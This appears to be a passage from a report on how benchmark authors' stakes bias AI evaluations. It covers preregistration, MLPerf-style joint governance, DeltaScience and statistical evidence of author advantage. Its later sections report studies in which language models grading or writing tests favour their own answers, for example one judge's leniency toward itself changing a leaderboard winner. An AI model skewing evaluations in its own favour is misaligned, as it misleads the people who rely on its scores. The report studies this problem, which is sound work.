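**Prior registration** limits an author's freedom to keep trying versions and report the best one. That practice is especially easy when another run costs almost nothing, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes. Registration cannot stop a determined liar, but a reliably dated record makes lying riskier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, reserves full credit for reports that state whether the authors registered their interpretation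 in advance, either in public or with a credible third party. *SlopBench* had no registered plan, and its measures, weights and harness entered the public code repository in a single step, so readers cannot tell from the repository which decisions came before the results.

An author may also run the whole test privately and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol to prevent this. It was tried on 14 existing models, registered on 25 March 2026, and then applied to six models that came out later, which nobody could have tested in advance. The protocol works less well for a builder. Tern's engineer could register a test for the next version of every agent, but she may already know what Tern's next version will be good at. AI research venues also did not require registration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility*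 (2025).

**Mechanical scoring** keeps the author, and any model that favours its own answers, from marking generously, but it does not prevent errors that affect one system more than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, marked 80.7% of its responses by automatically extracting a multiple-choice answer. The extraction software had trouble reading answers from Google's Gemini models. The researchers found this problem but warn that subtler ones may remain.

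A rule applied the same way to every case can still make many errors, as an example from outside AI benchmarking shows. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) used his own tool to look for citations to journals that publish almost anything for a fee. He limited his own discretion by leaving the scoring logic unchanged after seeing results, giving reasons for his choices and publishing the code. But the tool matched journals by name, and his audit found that for 19.6% of the citations it had first flagged under its strict rule, the evidence belonged to a different journal.

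Full release makes it harder to miscount or hide inconvenient results, and it lets anyone look for faulty tests, though someone still has to spend the time and money to do so. It also lets the questions leak into the training data of later models, which is why Iterate and many others keep theirs private. Partial release can permit some checks but not others. For example, Uchibeke's readers can recount his results but would need to rebuild his harness to test another company's product.

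**A right of reply for competitors** would deal with a problem the other safeguards mostly miss, which is that the author knows one product far better than the rest. If Tern had been required to send its rival the settings and the 105 failed tasks a few weeks before publication, the rival's engineers would probably have found the ten faulty tests that nobody at Tern had a reason to look for, and might also have corrected a bad setting. But they would have had no reason to report faulty tests that worked in their favour. A company that expected to lose might also try to delay publication, so the author would need to be free to publish after the deadline.

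None of the three benchmarks reports offering such a right, and researchers disagree about whether contact with the tested companies is desirable. *SlopBench* cites its authors' lack of consultation with model providers as a reason to trust its results, whereas Stenstrom and colleagues list the same fact as a concern. Both positions have merit, because consultation before the tasks are final might let a company influence or prepare for the test, but after the runs are over, the company can only dispute the results.

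### The choice of what to test

Suppose Tern's engineer adopts every safeguard except leaving out her own product. She discloses her job and registers a plan for 200 Python tasks and 100 Java tasks, explaining that this mix matches the proportions among Tern's customers. Automatic tests mark all the answers, she releases everything, and the rival gets its chance to reply. Tern's nine faulty tests and the rival's ten are now corrected. Tern still leads by 73% to 68% because two thirds of the tasks are in Python, and none of the safeguards changed that mix. If she leaves Tern's agent out after all, the same mix will still inflate the score of any other product that is good at Python.

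Registration comes closest to addressing the problem, if it happens early enough. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers whether a benchmark's developers publicly registered their design before building it, including their criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. Registering these criteria first would stop the engineer from dropping tasks because Tern's agent had failed them. But the engineer could honestly register "in proportion to our customers' requests" as a criterion, and it would still produce the mix of tasks that favours Tern.

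Releasing a benchmark's tasks and results lets readers adjust for its mix of tasks. A buyer who uses only Java, for example, can ignore the Python results and see whether a rival does better on Java. But release cannot make up for tasks that the author never wrote. Uchibeke's published runs, for instance, do not show how often his product blocks an honest payment. The Tencent tasks are public, but the internal usage figures behind their mix are not, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mix matches what users request.

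Such choices can have a much larger effect than the five points in the example. Stenstrom and colleagues compare part of IBIB with OfficeQA Pro, another test of work with business documents. The best systems score above 90 on the IBIB part and far lower on OfficeQA Pro. The researchers think this is probably because each task in that part comes with a thirty-page packet that always contains the answer, while OfficeQA Pro makes a system search a large archive first. Either could be a reasonable test of "document work". They suggest applying IBIB's procedure to a public set of tasks that someone else has written, so that Iterate would no longer choose the tasks. A company that keeps the choice can promise its rivals a right of reply, which lets them object to the tasks, but the company still decides whether to change them.

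## The case for joint control by competitors, users and outside experts

Joint control would take that final say away from the company. Its supporters think that anyone who knows enough to write a good benchmark probably has something to gain from it. Tern and its rival each want to sell an agent, customers want a test that resembles their own work, and academics want a result they can publish. Supporters would therefore divide control so that no single group can decide alone, rather than keep looking for disinterested people.

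MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf tests of AI hardware and software, has written this idea into its rules. Its review committee works by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". A company may vote even on a complaint about its own results, because its competitors vote too.

### Four powers that one author often holds

Whoever controls a benchmark admits the tasks, runs the tests, hears appeals about the results and decides when to release a new version. Tern's engineer had all four powers over RepairSet, and she could have biased the results through any of them without meaning to.

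In a joint scheme, companies and customers could choose the tasks together, each company could run its own product under common rules, a committee could hear appeals, and a separate publisher could set the release date in advance. Rivals can also write the tasks together, as they did for CodeReviewBench, a test of code review tools.

Dividing these powers helps only if the people who share them want different things. If Tern's agent and its rival's were both bad at Java, the two companies could agree to leave it out. Even a genuine compromise between them can mislead customers, so customers need some power of their own. With 150 tasks in each language, both agents would have scored 65% in the first results, and both companies might have accepted that as fair. But most of Tern's customers write Python, where Tern's agent is better, and the tie would have hidden that difference.

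### TPC and SPEC

The computer industry has worked roughly this way since 1988, when companies founded two bodies to agree on how to measure performance. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests database systems, and the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors and other equipment. In both, companies that help set the rules also compete under them.

The two bodies developed different checks. TPC's *Policies v6.20* lists a 2015 revision that added certification before publication and new audit rules for its Express class of benchmarks. SPEC relies more on competitors. Its *Open Systems Group Policies and Procedures Document* (2024) limits the initial 24-hour review to those who submit results. SPEC uses no independent auditor for its SPEC CPU 2026 processor test. It assumes the tester is honest and knows the system better than outsiders do, sets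 reproducibility requirements and encourages peer review. MLCommons (2026) names both bodies as models for its newest suite, MLPerf Endpoints.

### How MLPerf divides the work

MLPerf measures how fast a computer system trains an AI model to a set accuracy, or how fast it runs a trained one. Each company tests its own system, so the consortium must define a fair test and catch entries that break the rules. Its general submission rules (May 2024 version) divide this work among several groups.

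A working group of MLCommons members chooses the tasks. Members propose a subject area, and the group tries to agree in one or two meetings before voting. A task force then drafts the benchmark, and an advisory board for that subject approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. The working group must still accept the finished version, and it may add no more than two benchmarks per round. The advisory board is meant to bring in opinions from people who do not submit results, but some groups, such as the one for high-performance computing, may replace the board with their own consensus.

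The benchmark then freezes in stages. Its code must be complete 16 weeks before the deadline, after which only bug fixes are allowed, and those stop four weeks before the deadline. Tern's engineer could correct RepairSet after seeing which tasks her agent had failed, whereas an MLPerf company that finds a mistake in the last month can't get it fixed before the deadline, and neither can its rivals.

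Companies upload their entries in encrypted form, so none can adjust its own after seeing the others. An entry includes logs, a description of the machine and the code needed to reproduce the result. Half an hour after the deadline, every company receives a summary of all the results, and the review begins. The organisers rank the companies by number of results and pair neighbours on the list to review each other, so large entrants tend to be paired together. Every submitter may also inspect the other entries. An objection has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.

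The two companies first try to settle the matter between themselves. If they fail, the review committee looks for what the rules call "grudging consensus", and as a last resort the submitters vote. Each organisation has one vote, which it shares with its parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. Chairs who have submitted nothing vote only to break a tie, and if none is willing, a random number generator breaks it.

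If nine companies voted on a complaint against Tern, Tern would presumably support itself and its main rival would oppose it, so the other seven would decide. The submitters can also vote by a two-thirds majority to exclude an entry they judge deceptive. For lesser problems, the committee can ask the company to correct the entry, withdraw it or move it to the open division, where the rules are looser. It may waive a correction that would change performance by less than 2% and would not change the order of the competitors.

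Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, an auditor also checks that the hardware matches the company's description and that the company runs the code it submitted. The company must explain any hardware discrepancy in writing.

After publication, any member of MLCommons may complain that a result broke the rules, provided that a correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. A panel of at least four chairs screens the complaint. If the chairs take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, so at this stage the consortium does rely on neutrality. The investigator's report stays confidential.

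The consortium enforces its rules mainly through its control of the MLPerf name. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any company that uses the benchmark without submitting to review to disclose that its result is unverified. This makes the safeguards more binding than those in the three company benchmarks of the previous section, where the author would have had to impose any penalty on itself.

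The rules are weakest on withdrawal. In MLCommons's sample schedule, a company can withdraw some or all of its results up to 19 days after the deadline, well after seeing everyone else's. The committee's discussions are confidential, and the consortium later deletes the private copies of the entries. A company that loses can therefore drop out without the public ever knowing, much as Tern could decide not to publish RepairSet.

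Speed is also easier to agree on than quality. MLPerf companies can argue about whether an entry followed the rules, but they seldom need to argue about how to measure time. A committee for RepairSet would have to decide whether an unusual repair was a good one, and each company would have an interest in the decision. In a talk summarised by Tech Field Day, David Kanter, a co-founder of MLCommons, acknowledged that assessing the quality of AI agents is a complex problem. The consortium has nevertheless started to organise work on agents, and the menu on its *MLPerf Automotive* page lists a working group called MLPerf Agent.

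### DeltaScience: three layers, mostly one company

*DeltaScience* (2026), an agent benchmark from November 2026, is already an attempt to divide these powers. It tests agents on scientific work, such as reconstructing the boundary of the hot plasma in a fusion experiment from magnetic measurements. Its first version ranks 11 combinations of a model and a harness, each run five times on each of 65 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running in the company's Codex agent, came first with 61.3 points out of 100.

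*DeltaScience* describes three independent layers. DeltaScience Benchmark, a non-profit, sets the scientific standards, admits tasks and releases versions. Playground collects tasks from the public and runs competitions with incentives for task authors. Bohrium supplies the computing and has no part in admission. This split makes sense because people who run a contest for new tasks may want to admit many of them, and those who supply computing may favour tasks that use a lot of it.

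The technical part of the separation is in place. In each run, the agent and the grading program work in separate sealed environments. The agent's environment contains no reference answers or grading scripts, so the agent would find it hard to get the answers. Digital fingerprints tie every result to an exact version of the task, which makes it hard for anyone to change a task unnoticed after the run.

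The separation between people is much weaker. DeltaScience lists 33 contributors from nine institutions, and 25 of them belong to one company, DP Technology. These 25 include 13 of the 20 people who wrote, verified or reviewed tasks, all nine who worked on the infrastructure and analysis (one of whom also worked on tasks), and four of the six advisers and leaders. One of the leaders also belongs to the other main partner, the AI for Science Institute in Beijing. DP Technology is credited on at least 49 of the 65 tasks and is the only institution credited on at least 24 of them.

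The governance description includes no board, voting rule or appeals procedure, so the non-profit's independence from the company is still mostly a plan. New tasks from outside authors could make the non-profit more independent in practice, if people outside the company also decide which tasks to admit.

DP Technology made none of the ten models in the ranking, so it has no obvious favourite among them. That is reassuring, but it has little to do with the three layers. Neither the makers of the models nor the laboratories that might buy them have a vote. *DeltaScience* divides the jobs but does not yet assign them to parties with different interests. Outsiders cannot make up for this by checking the tasks themselves, because only three examples are public.

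### Blocked tasks, slow agreement and missing voices

Under the MLPerf rules, a company that expects to fail a proposed task can oppose it both when the working group picks subject areas and when the group decides whether to accept the finished benchmark. The company would need allies to win a vote, and a chip maker may find them among the companies that build servers around its chips. A chip maker shares one vote with its subsidiaries, but a separate server company has its own vote and may have much the same interest. Blocking is also hard to detect from outside, because a task that never leaves the working group produces no results.

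The results show that Nvidia dominates, but not that it blocks anything. HPCwire (2022) described Nvidia as the only company to have run every test in the closed division, which has the strictest rules, in every round. Koparkar (2026), writing on Nvidia's own blog, reports that Nvidia's platform was again the only one with results on every test in the November 2026 training round. This may be because the tests suit Nvidia's chips or because only Nvidia can afford the engineering.

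The other companies each skipped at least one test. A company that can skip a test has less reason to block it, which probably reduces conflict within the consortium. But buyers get incomplete results, and the missing ones may be for the tests where a product is weakest.

The consortium can answer that its advisory boards have to approve most new tasks, and that Nvidia's competitors help to run it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists two chairs for that working group, one from the chip maker AMD and one from the computer maker Dell. AMD says it has helped to define the workloads and rules of MLPerf Endpoints from the start. This is a good answer to the fear that Nvidia alone will decide, but a weaker one for buyers, because AMD, Dell and Nvidia all sell hardware and may share an interest in tests that make new hardware look worth buying.

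Agreement also takes a long time. The standard timetable starts 28 weeks before the deadline, and publication follows almost four weeks after it. A model that was new when the working group began its discussions may be out of date by then. MLCommons agrees that the old six-month cycle is too slow for buyers when major models appear every few weeks. With MLPerf Endpoints, it has moved to rolling submissions, so a company can publish at any time after peer review and audit.

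The MLCommons submission tools now automatically check whether an entry has between seven and 32 measurement points, whether its speed figures are consistent with one another and whether its accuracy reaches the target. This leaves reviewers more time for the harder questions. But rolling submissions mainly speed up the results, since members still have to agree on what to test. They may also weaken a useful protection, because a company can see its rivals' published scores before deciding whether to enter.

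Small companies have the same formal vote as Nvidia but may struggle to use it. Under the general rules, a submitter must register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. It must then review at least one competitor's entry and answer objections to its own within days. A start-up may have to take an engineer off its product to do this work, which a large company can assign to a team.

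Export law prevents some competitors from taking part fully, which leaves the balance of interests incomplete. MLCommons' *Get Involved* excludes affiliates, a looser class of participant, from what it calls closed activities. Entities on the restricted lists of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, can join only as affiliates.

MLCommons replies that it is more open than this suggests. It has more than 125 member organisations, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reported a university and one individual among the new submitters. In *CORRECTION*, a June 2026 press release on its training results, MLCommons invited "submitters and other stakeholders" to join the working group and help develop the benchmark. It also invites business buyers to join an advisory council.

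These are real opportunities to take part, especially the working groups, where members choose the tasks. But an advisory council can only advise, and only companies with results of their own have a regular vote in the review of results. SPEC's Embedded Group similarly lets outsiders join committees by invitation as supporting contributors, who pay no dues to SPEC and have no vote.

Giving users more votes would solve only part of the problem. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, propose LatamBoard, a shared site where Latin American universities, public bodies, professions and companies would publish benchmarks and run them on any AI system. They argue writing a benchmark takes four kinds of expertise that one person almost never has. A doctor knows what a correct answer is, but someone else has to turn that judgement into a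 scoring rule, draw a representative sample of cases and build software that runs reliably. They call this the Access Problem, and think money and computing power cannot solve it while subject experts remain excluded.

A doctor on an MLPerf advisory board would face the same problem. She could reject a bad medical task, but she would depend on engineers, most of them from the competing companies, to write a better one. Daniel and colleagues want technology that would let such experts write benchmarks directly, but concede that nobody has built it yet. They also leave open who would maintain the benchmarks and pay for the computing. In fields such as health care, they add, a benchmark needs the profession's authority behind it, and the Latin American institutions that could provide this have not yet organised to do so.

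## How much an author's stake shifts the results

Neutral testers, binding safeguards and joint committees take time and money, and whether they are worth it depends partly on how much an author with a stake in the result can shift a score. No single figure measures this, but a simple calculation shows how much an author can gain from choice alone, and research on data-analysis methods shows how often authors' wins hold up in later tests. For AI, the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models write or mark the tests they take.

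### Choosing among designs

Suppose Tern's engineer has several equally defensible designs for RepairSet. One has more Java tasks, another has a longer time limit, and a third gives half marks for a partial repair. Across all such designs, the lead of Tern's agent over its rival averages zero, with a standard deviation of three points. Tern's expected lead is therefore zero if she picks a design without knowing which one suits Tern, but positive if she tries several and publishes the one that gives Tern the largest lead.

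Her gain depends on the number of designs, N. If the leads are independent and normally distributed, and each has probability Φ(x) of falling below a value x, then all N fall below x with probability Φ(x) to the power N. The largest lead averages 0.56 standard deviations for two designs, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. With a standard deviation of three points, Tern would lead on average by 1.7, 3.5 or 5.6 points with an agent no better than its rival's. Most of the gain comes from the first five designs, and the next fifteen add only 2.1 points.

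Like versions of one agent, designs that share tasks or runs tend to give similar results. If the results of every pair of designs have a correlation of ρ, the engineer can exploit only the variation that the designs do not share, and her gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to 1.7 points for five designs and 2.8 for twenty. The gain disappears if she reports the average over all the designs she tried.

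In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) examined how much room such choices leave in practice. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive and analysed it in 288 ways, combining nine selections of data sets, two measures of performance, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of aggregating results across data sets. Eight methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, a basic reference that ignores all information about the individual patient, never ranked above third. Ten of the 13 methods also came last, or tied for last, at least once.

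Few honest researchers would try 288 analyses, so Nießl and colleagues also improved each method's rank one choice at a time. Eleven of the 13 methods needed changes to at most two of the four choices, and eight reached the best rank that any of the 288 analyses gave them. The performance measure and the choice of data sets mattered most. The other choices made much less difference once those two were fixed, which suggests that outsiders who want to limit an author's freedom should start with the tasks and the scoring rule. However, these results are about ranks, which can change even when scores differ by very little.

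Authors also tend to spend more effort on their own systems. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), describes an extreme case. SMOTE is a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, to the data from which a program learns. The researchers who proposed a variant called G-SMOTE chose its settings from 294 configurations but tried only two for the original SMOTE. If all the configurations were independent and equally good, picking the best result would raise the new method's expected score by about 2.9 standard deviations and the old one's by 0.6. Similar configurations give similar results, so the real gap between these gains must be smaller, but it still favours the new method.

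A larger benchmark reduces the part of an author's gain that comes from lucky scores. It doesn't reduce the effect of a bad setting in a rival's product, which lowers the rival's score by as many points on 3,000 tasks as on 300. When Tern's engineer corrected only the faulty tests that her own agent had failed, she added three points to Tern's lead, nearly as much as she would gain by picking the best of five independent designs.

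### The same methods, tested later by others

One way to measure the effect of an author's stake is to have people without one repeat the comparison. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, looked at such repeats for programs that clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. From 27 studies, they collected pairs of methods that researchers had compared at least twice, first in the paper that introduced the newer method and later in a paper by people who had developed neither. Some of the later papers introduced a third method, whose developers wanted it to win but had no obvious reason to care how the other two ranked.

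| What counts as one comparison | Newer method won in the paper introducing it | Newer method won in later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| A whole paper (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| A substudy within a paper (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half the time, so the 64.3% suggests some real progress. But progress cannot easily explain the difference between the columns, because the same pairs appear in both. The gap is about 30 percentage points for whole papers and 22 for substudies. It is smaller for substudies because authors who rank their method first overall often report that it lost on some individual tests. This fits what Norel and colleagues found about methods measured in several ways.

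A little freedom to choose which comparisons to report can produce gaps this large. If a method has a 64.3% chance of winning any one comparison, an author who runs three independent comparisons and can choose which to report will have at least one win 95.4% of the time. For the substudies, a choice between two comparisons is enough to raise 61.2% to 84.9%. This arithmetic does not show that any of these authors hid a result, but it does suggest that a modest amount of trying things out, as happens in most projects, could account for the whole difference.

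Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically or assess the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method and expected those papers to be optimistic, which could have affected how he read unclear graphs. Methods may have changed between the first comparison and the later ones, and papers often combined them with different processing steps. Nobody could check whether the later authors were actually neutral. The researchers could not calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons depend on one another. A pair tested in many later papers also counts more often in the right-hand column.

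The study also cannot separate the possible causes. An author may have tuned her own method more carefully or chosen favourable data, or she may have published because her method happened to win. The study counts wins without recording their size, so readers cannot use it to work out how many points to take off an author's score.

### Sixty-eight winners in 69 studies

The SMOTE review shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Of the 69 studies it collected that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own was the best overall, though 41 of these mentioned some exception. The remaining study found no advantage over simple alternatives, and it was the only one with a plan registered in advance. A single study cannot show that registration made the difference, since researchers willing to register may also be more willing to report a disappointing result.

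All 68 claims could be true if each new method improved on the ones before it. Consistent with this, Intharah and colleagues find that a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. But the improvements should then add up, and an independent 2019 comparison of 85 such methods on 104 data sets found that the ten best were almost level with one another. Depending on the learning algorithm, the best of them beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 on a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. That comparison included only some of the methods in the review and none of the later ones, so more recent methods may have done better.

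Intharah and colleagues also collected 1,395 published comparisons between authors' own methods and plain SMOTE that had a clear winner. The authors' methods won 79.0% of them. They won less often on data the authors had modified or generated themselves (75.3%) than on original data (80.1%).

How authors chose settings looks like a more serious problem. In 35 of 71 studies, they chose the settings of their own method, or the amount of artificial data, using results on the same data that produced the final scores. The share was 36% before 2010 and has been 54% since 2021. Only nine studies properly separated choosing settings from final scoring.

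The choice of measure had a large effect too. Intharah and colleagues ran their own test comparing SMOTE with doing nothing, on 636 combinations of a data set and a learning algorithm. SMOTE won 83.5% of them by G-mean, which combines the success rates on the rare and the common class. It won 49.7% by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a program ranks rare cases above common ones, and 34.3% by a third measure, which penalizes false alarms more. An author could therefore use the same runs to argue that SMOTE usually helps, makes no difference or usually does harm. G-mean was the most popular measure in the collection, and the main reason given for choosing it was its popularity. A whole field can settle in this way on the measure that makes its methods look best, without anyone intending to mislead.

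The review is limited because the researchers picked the papers by hand and favoured influential ones. It also relied on AI agents for much of the extraction, which they did under the researchers' rules, with checks by people and other models.

Buchka's study and the SMOTE review examined methods for analysing data, not AI products. The academics in them wanted to publish, whereas a company wants to sell and can withhold a bad result. A company also has competitors with the money and motive to check its claims. The bias probably runs in the same direction for AI products, but the percentages may differ.

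Evidence about AI companies is thinner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the ability of AI models separately from benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading companies had published a score and from all other benchmarks. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, which it calls a small difference. This is some evidence that selective reporting and training for particular tests have not distorted the overall results much. It is weak evidence about authorship, because the first group included any benchmark on which one of the eight companies had published a score, regardless of who wrote the benchmark.

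### Models that mark their own answers

Judge models make it easier to measure favouritism, because researchers can give the same answer to several judges. K-Dense, which runs an online agent for scientific work, gave 178 of its users' requests to nine AI models, leaving its own agent out of the test. Three judge models scored each result out of ten without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested.

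*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares the score a judge gives its own work with the scores the other judges give it, then subtracts the same difference for everyone else's work. This removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and the real quality of its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work 7.90, about 0.2 points less than the other judges did, but gave the other eight models about a full point less than those judges did. It was therefore less strict with itself by 0.83 points. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives only 0.11.

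That was enough to change the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the combined results, 0.42 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The other two judges both ranked Claude first, and their scores alone would give it a lead of about 0.1 points. Brueckner and colleagues treat the top of the table as unresolved. No human expert scored the work, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected real faults in Claude's answers that the other judges missed.

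A larger panel of models gives a better idea of how much a model typically favours itself. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven openly available models answer questions about images, then had each model mark all eleven models' answers against a reference answer. Even with a reference answer, every model favoured itself, after allowing for each model's ability and each judge's leniency. The average gain was 2.6 points, and the smallest model gained 12.9. A majority vote of all eleven judges agreed with human markers on 96.0% of 400 sampled conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

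The effect also varied in the medical study mentioned earlier, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with a range from 0.32 to 2.94. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as a familiar style, and hiding the names would not help much.

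Some apparent self-preference may be poor judgement. A model that cannot solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot recognise the right one, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested earlier findings against this possibility, and only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant. However, those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference, so most of the effect remained after the correction.

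### Models that write the test

An author who writes the questions can influence the result before anyone marks an answer. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts in languages with little written material online, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated each text into English, and the model that had written it marked the translations. The table gives each model's average rank across four languages, where 1 is best.

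| Translator | Test by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. To find out how much of this advantage came from writing the test alone, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with an independent scoring program. The advantage was then 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. When the models also did the marking, it rose to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55 respectively. Most of Claude's advantage therefore seems to come from marking, and most of GPT's from writing the test.

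The likely reason is that a model that knows a language poorly falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than its competitors do. Gemini's texts became outright repetitive in 22.3% of cases. When the models had to supply a reference translation alongside the text, they also tended to write texts they could translate well. Tern's engineer ran a similar risk when she wrote tests around her own agent's draft repairs.

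These languages are close to a worst case, and the researchers could not easily measure the bias in widely used languages because all three models translated them almost perfectly. Four of the five authors work at Google, which makes Gemini, though their results do not favour Gemini.

Other tests suggest that who writes the questions has little effect on average but can greatly change one system's score. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use outside tools, contains tasks written by models from several of the families it tests. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks. But one small OpenAI model scored 28.2 points higher, and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax scored 19.0 points lower.

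The difference affected GLM-5.1's standing on the leaderboard. It scored 71.9 on tasks from its own family and 46.4 on the rest. Its overall score of 50.3 put it clearly ahead of the third-placed model, but without its own family's tasks the two would have been level. The three scores imply that those tasks made up only about 15% of its total.

*SemVerBench* found no significant favouritism and is the best evidence on the other side. Its design helps to explain the result. All three model families received the same instructions for proposing questions, and the researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independently written programs to supply the correct ones. A model could therefore influence only the choice of questions, which was the weaker source of bias for two of the three models in the translation study.

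With so few questions per family, a moderate advantage is still possible. Every model except Gemini scored 2.7 to 10 points higher on its own family's questions, but models from the same company share questions, so these are not five separate findings. At about 80% accuracy, a gap would need to be roughly 12 points to be significant. An advantage the size of the average in the image study would almost certainly have gone undetected.

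### Telling bias from a better system

A system may win its own maker's test because it is the best one. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the judges as a group also ranked it first by a wide margin. Its bias, measured on the same answers, was 0.97 positions, slightly below average. The two Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers above a competitor's, because the answers were weak, yet each still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Counting wins would have made Claude look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look impartial.

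For products, the equivalent is to keep the systems the same and change who writes the benchmark. Suppose Tern leads its rival by eight points on its own benchmark, RepairSet, and trails by four on the rival's. If each company gains equally from writing the test, Tern's real lead is two points and the author's advantage is six, because two plus six is eight and two minus six is minus four. With only two companies, the equal gain has to be assumed. If several makers of code review tools each wrote a benchmark and ran every product on every benchmark, one could estimate each maker's advantage separately.

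The benchmarks would have to cover the same kind of work. If RepairSet tests Python repairs and the rival's benchmark tests Java, part of the six points is a real difference in what the products do well. A customer who writes Python would be wrong to subtract that part.

Agreement among outside judges is also an imperfect standard, because they can all share a preference, and this would not show up as self-preference. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the rankings, and the doctors who were to review the answers had not finished. *Who Judges Matters* examines one possible cause of bias by recording how predictable each judge finds an answer's wording and checking whether this explains the judge's preference for its own family. Tasks with answers that a program can check do not depend on judges' preferences, although someone still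 has to choose the tasks.

Finally, a researcher needs enough tasks. If systems answer about 80% of questions correctly, a researcher would need around 1,000 questions from a system's own maker and another 1,000 from other authors to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage. Few of the benchmarks discussed so far are close to that size.

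## Whether results hold when others rerun them on many platforms

To separate Tern's real lead from the advantage of writing the benchmark, somebody has to run both companies' products on both companies' benchmarks. In cross-platform validation, the general form of this check, people without a stake rerun a benchmark on several competing platforms to see whether the published scores and rankings hold. This takes more work than recounting an author's results, because the testers have to produce new results.

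### How a rerun works

The testers first freeze the benchmark, so that every platform gets the same tasks, time limits and scoring rule. Then they choose the platforms, which should include the author's own product, the rivals in the author's table and any strong competitor the author left out. Tern's engineer left out one such competitor because of its licence fee, and a rerun without it could confirm her ranking and still mislead buyers.

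Next, the testers set up each product as its maker advises. Authors often use default settings instead. Greptile's *AI CODE REVIEW BENCHMARKS* (2025), from a company that sells an AI code review tool, compares five tools with no custom rules or fine-tuning. This may still favor Greptile's own tool, which is one of the five, because its engineers probably know what its defaults do well. Testers can avoid most arguments about settings by asking every maker for written advice before a fixed date. They should accept only advice that customers also receive, or a maker could tune its product for the test.

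A product can be missing from an outsider's comparison for reasons unrelated to its quality. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, wanted to include Graphite in its comparison of code review products, but a fault in Graphite's dashboard stopped it from switching on automatic reviews. AIMultiple contacted the support team on 25 October 2025 and followed up by email and on Slack, but never solved the problem.

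The testers then run each platform several times. AIMultiple gave each tool its own copy of the test material, which kept one tool from reading another's comments. Whoever marks the answers should not know which product wrote them.

Finally, the testers compare their results with the author's. If every score falls by ten points, the ranking has held but the scores have not. This may not matter to a buyer choosing between products, but it should matter to one who needs to know how many bugs a product will miss. Researchers often compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

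### Two products on two benchmarks

Suppose that companies A and B each write a benchmark, and neutral testers run both products on both.

| | A's benchmark | B's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A's product | 70 | 55 |
| B's product | 60 | 65 |
| A's lead | +10 | −10 |

A's average lead is zero, so the products look equally good. Relative to that average, each company gains ten points on its own test, so the author's advantage is ten points. A's lead changes by twenty points between the tests because A loses its advantage and B gains one.

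A's score falls by 15 points on B's benchmark. Of those, ten come from losing the advantage and five from B's benchmark being harder, since the two products average 65 on A's benchmark and 60 on B's. The added difficulty also explains why B's score rises by only five points.

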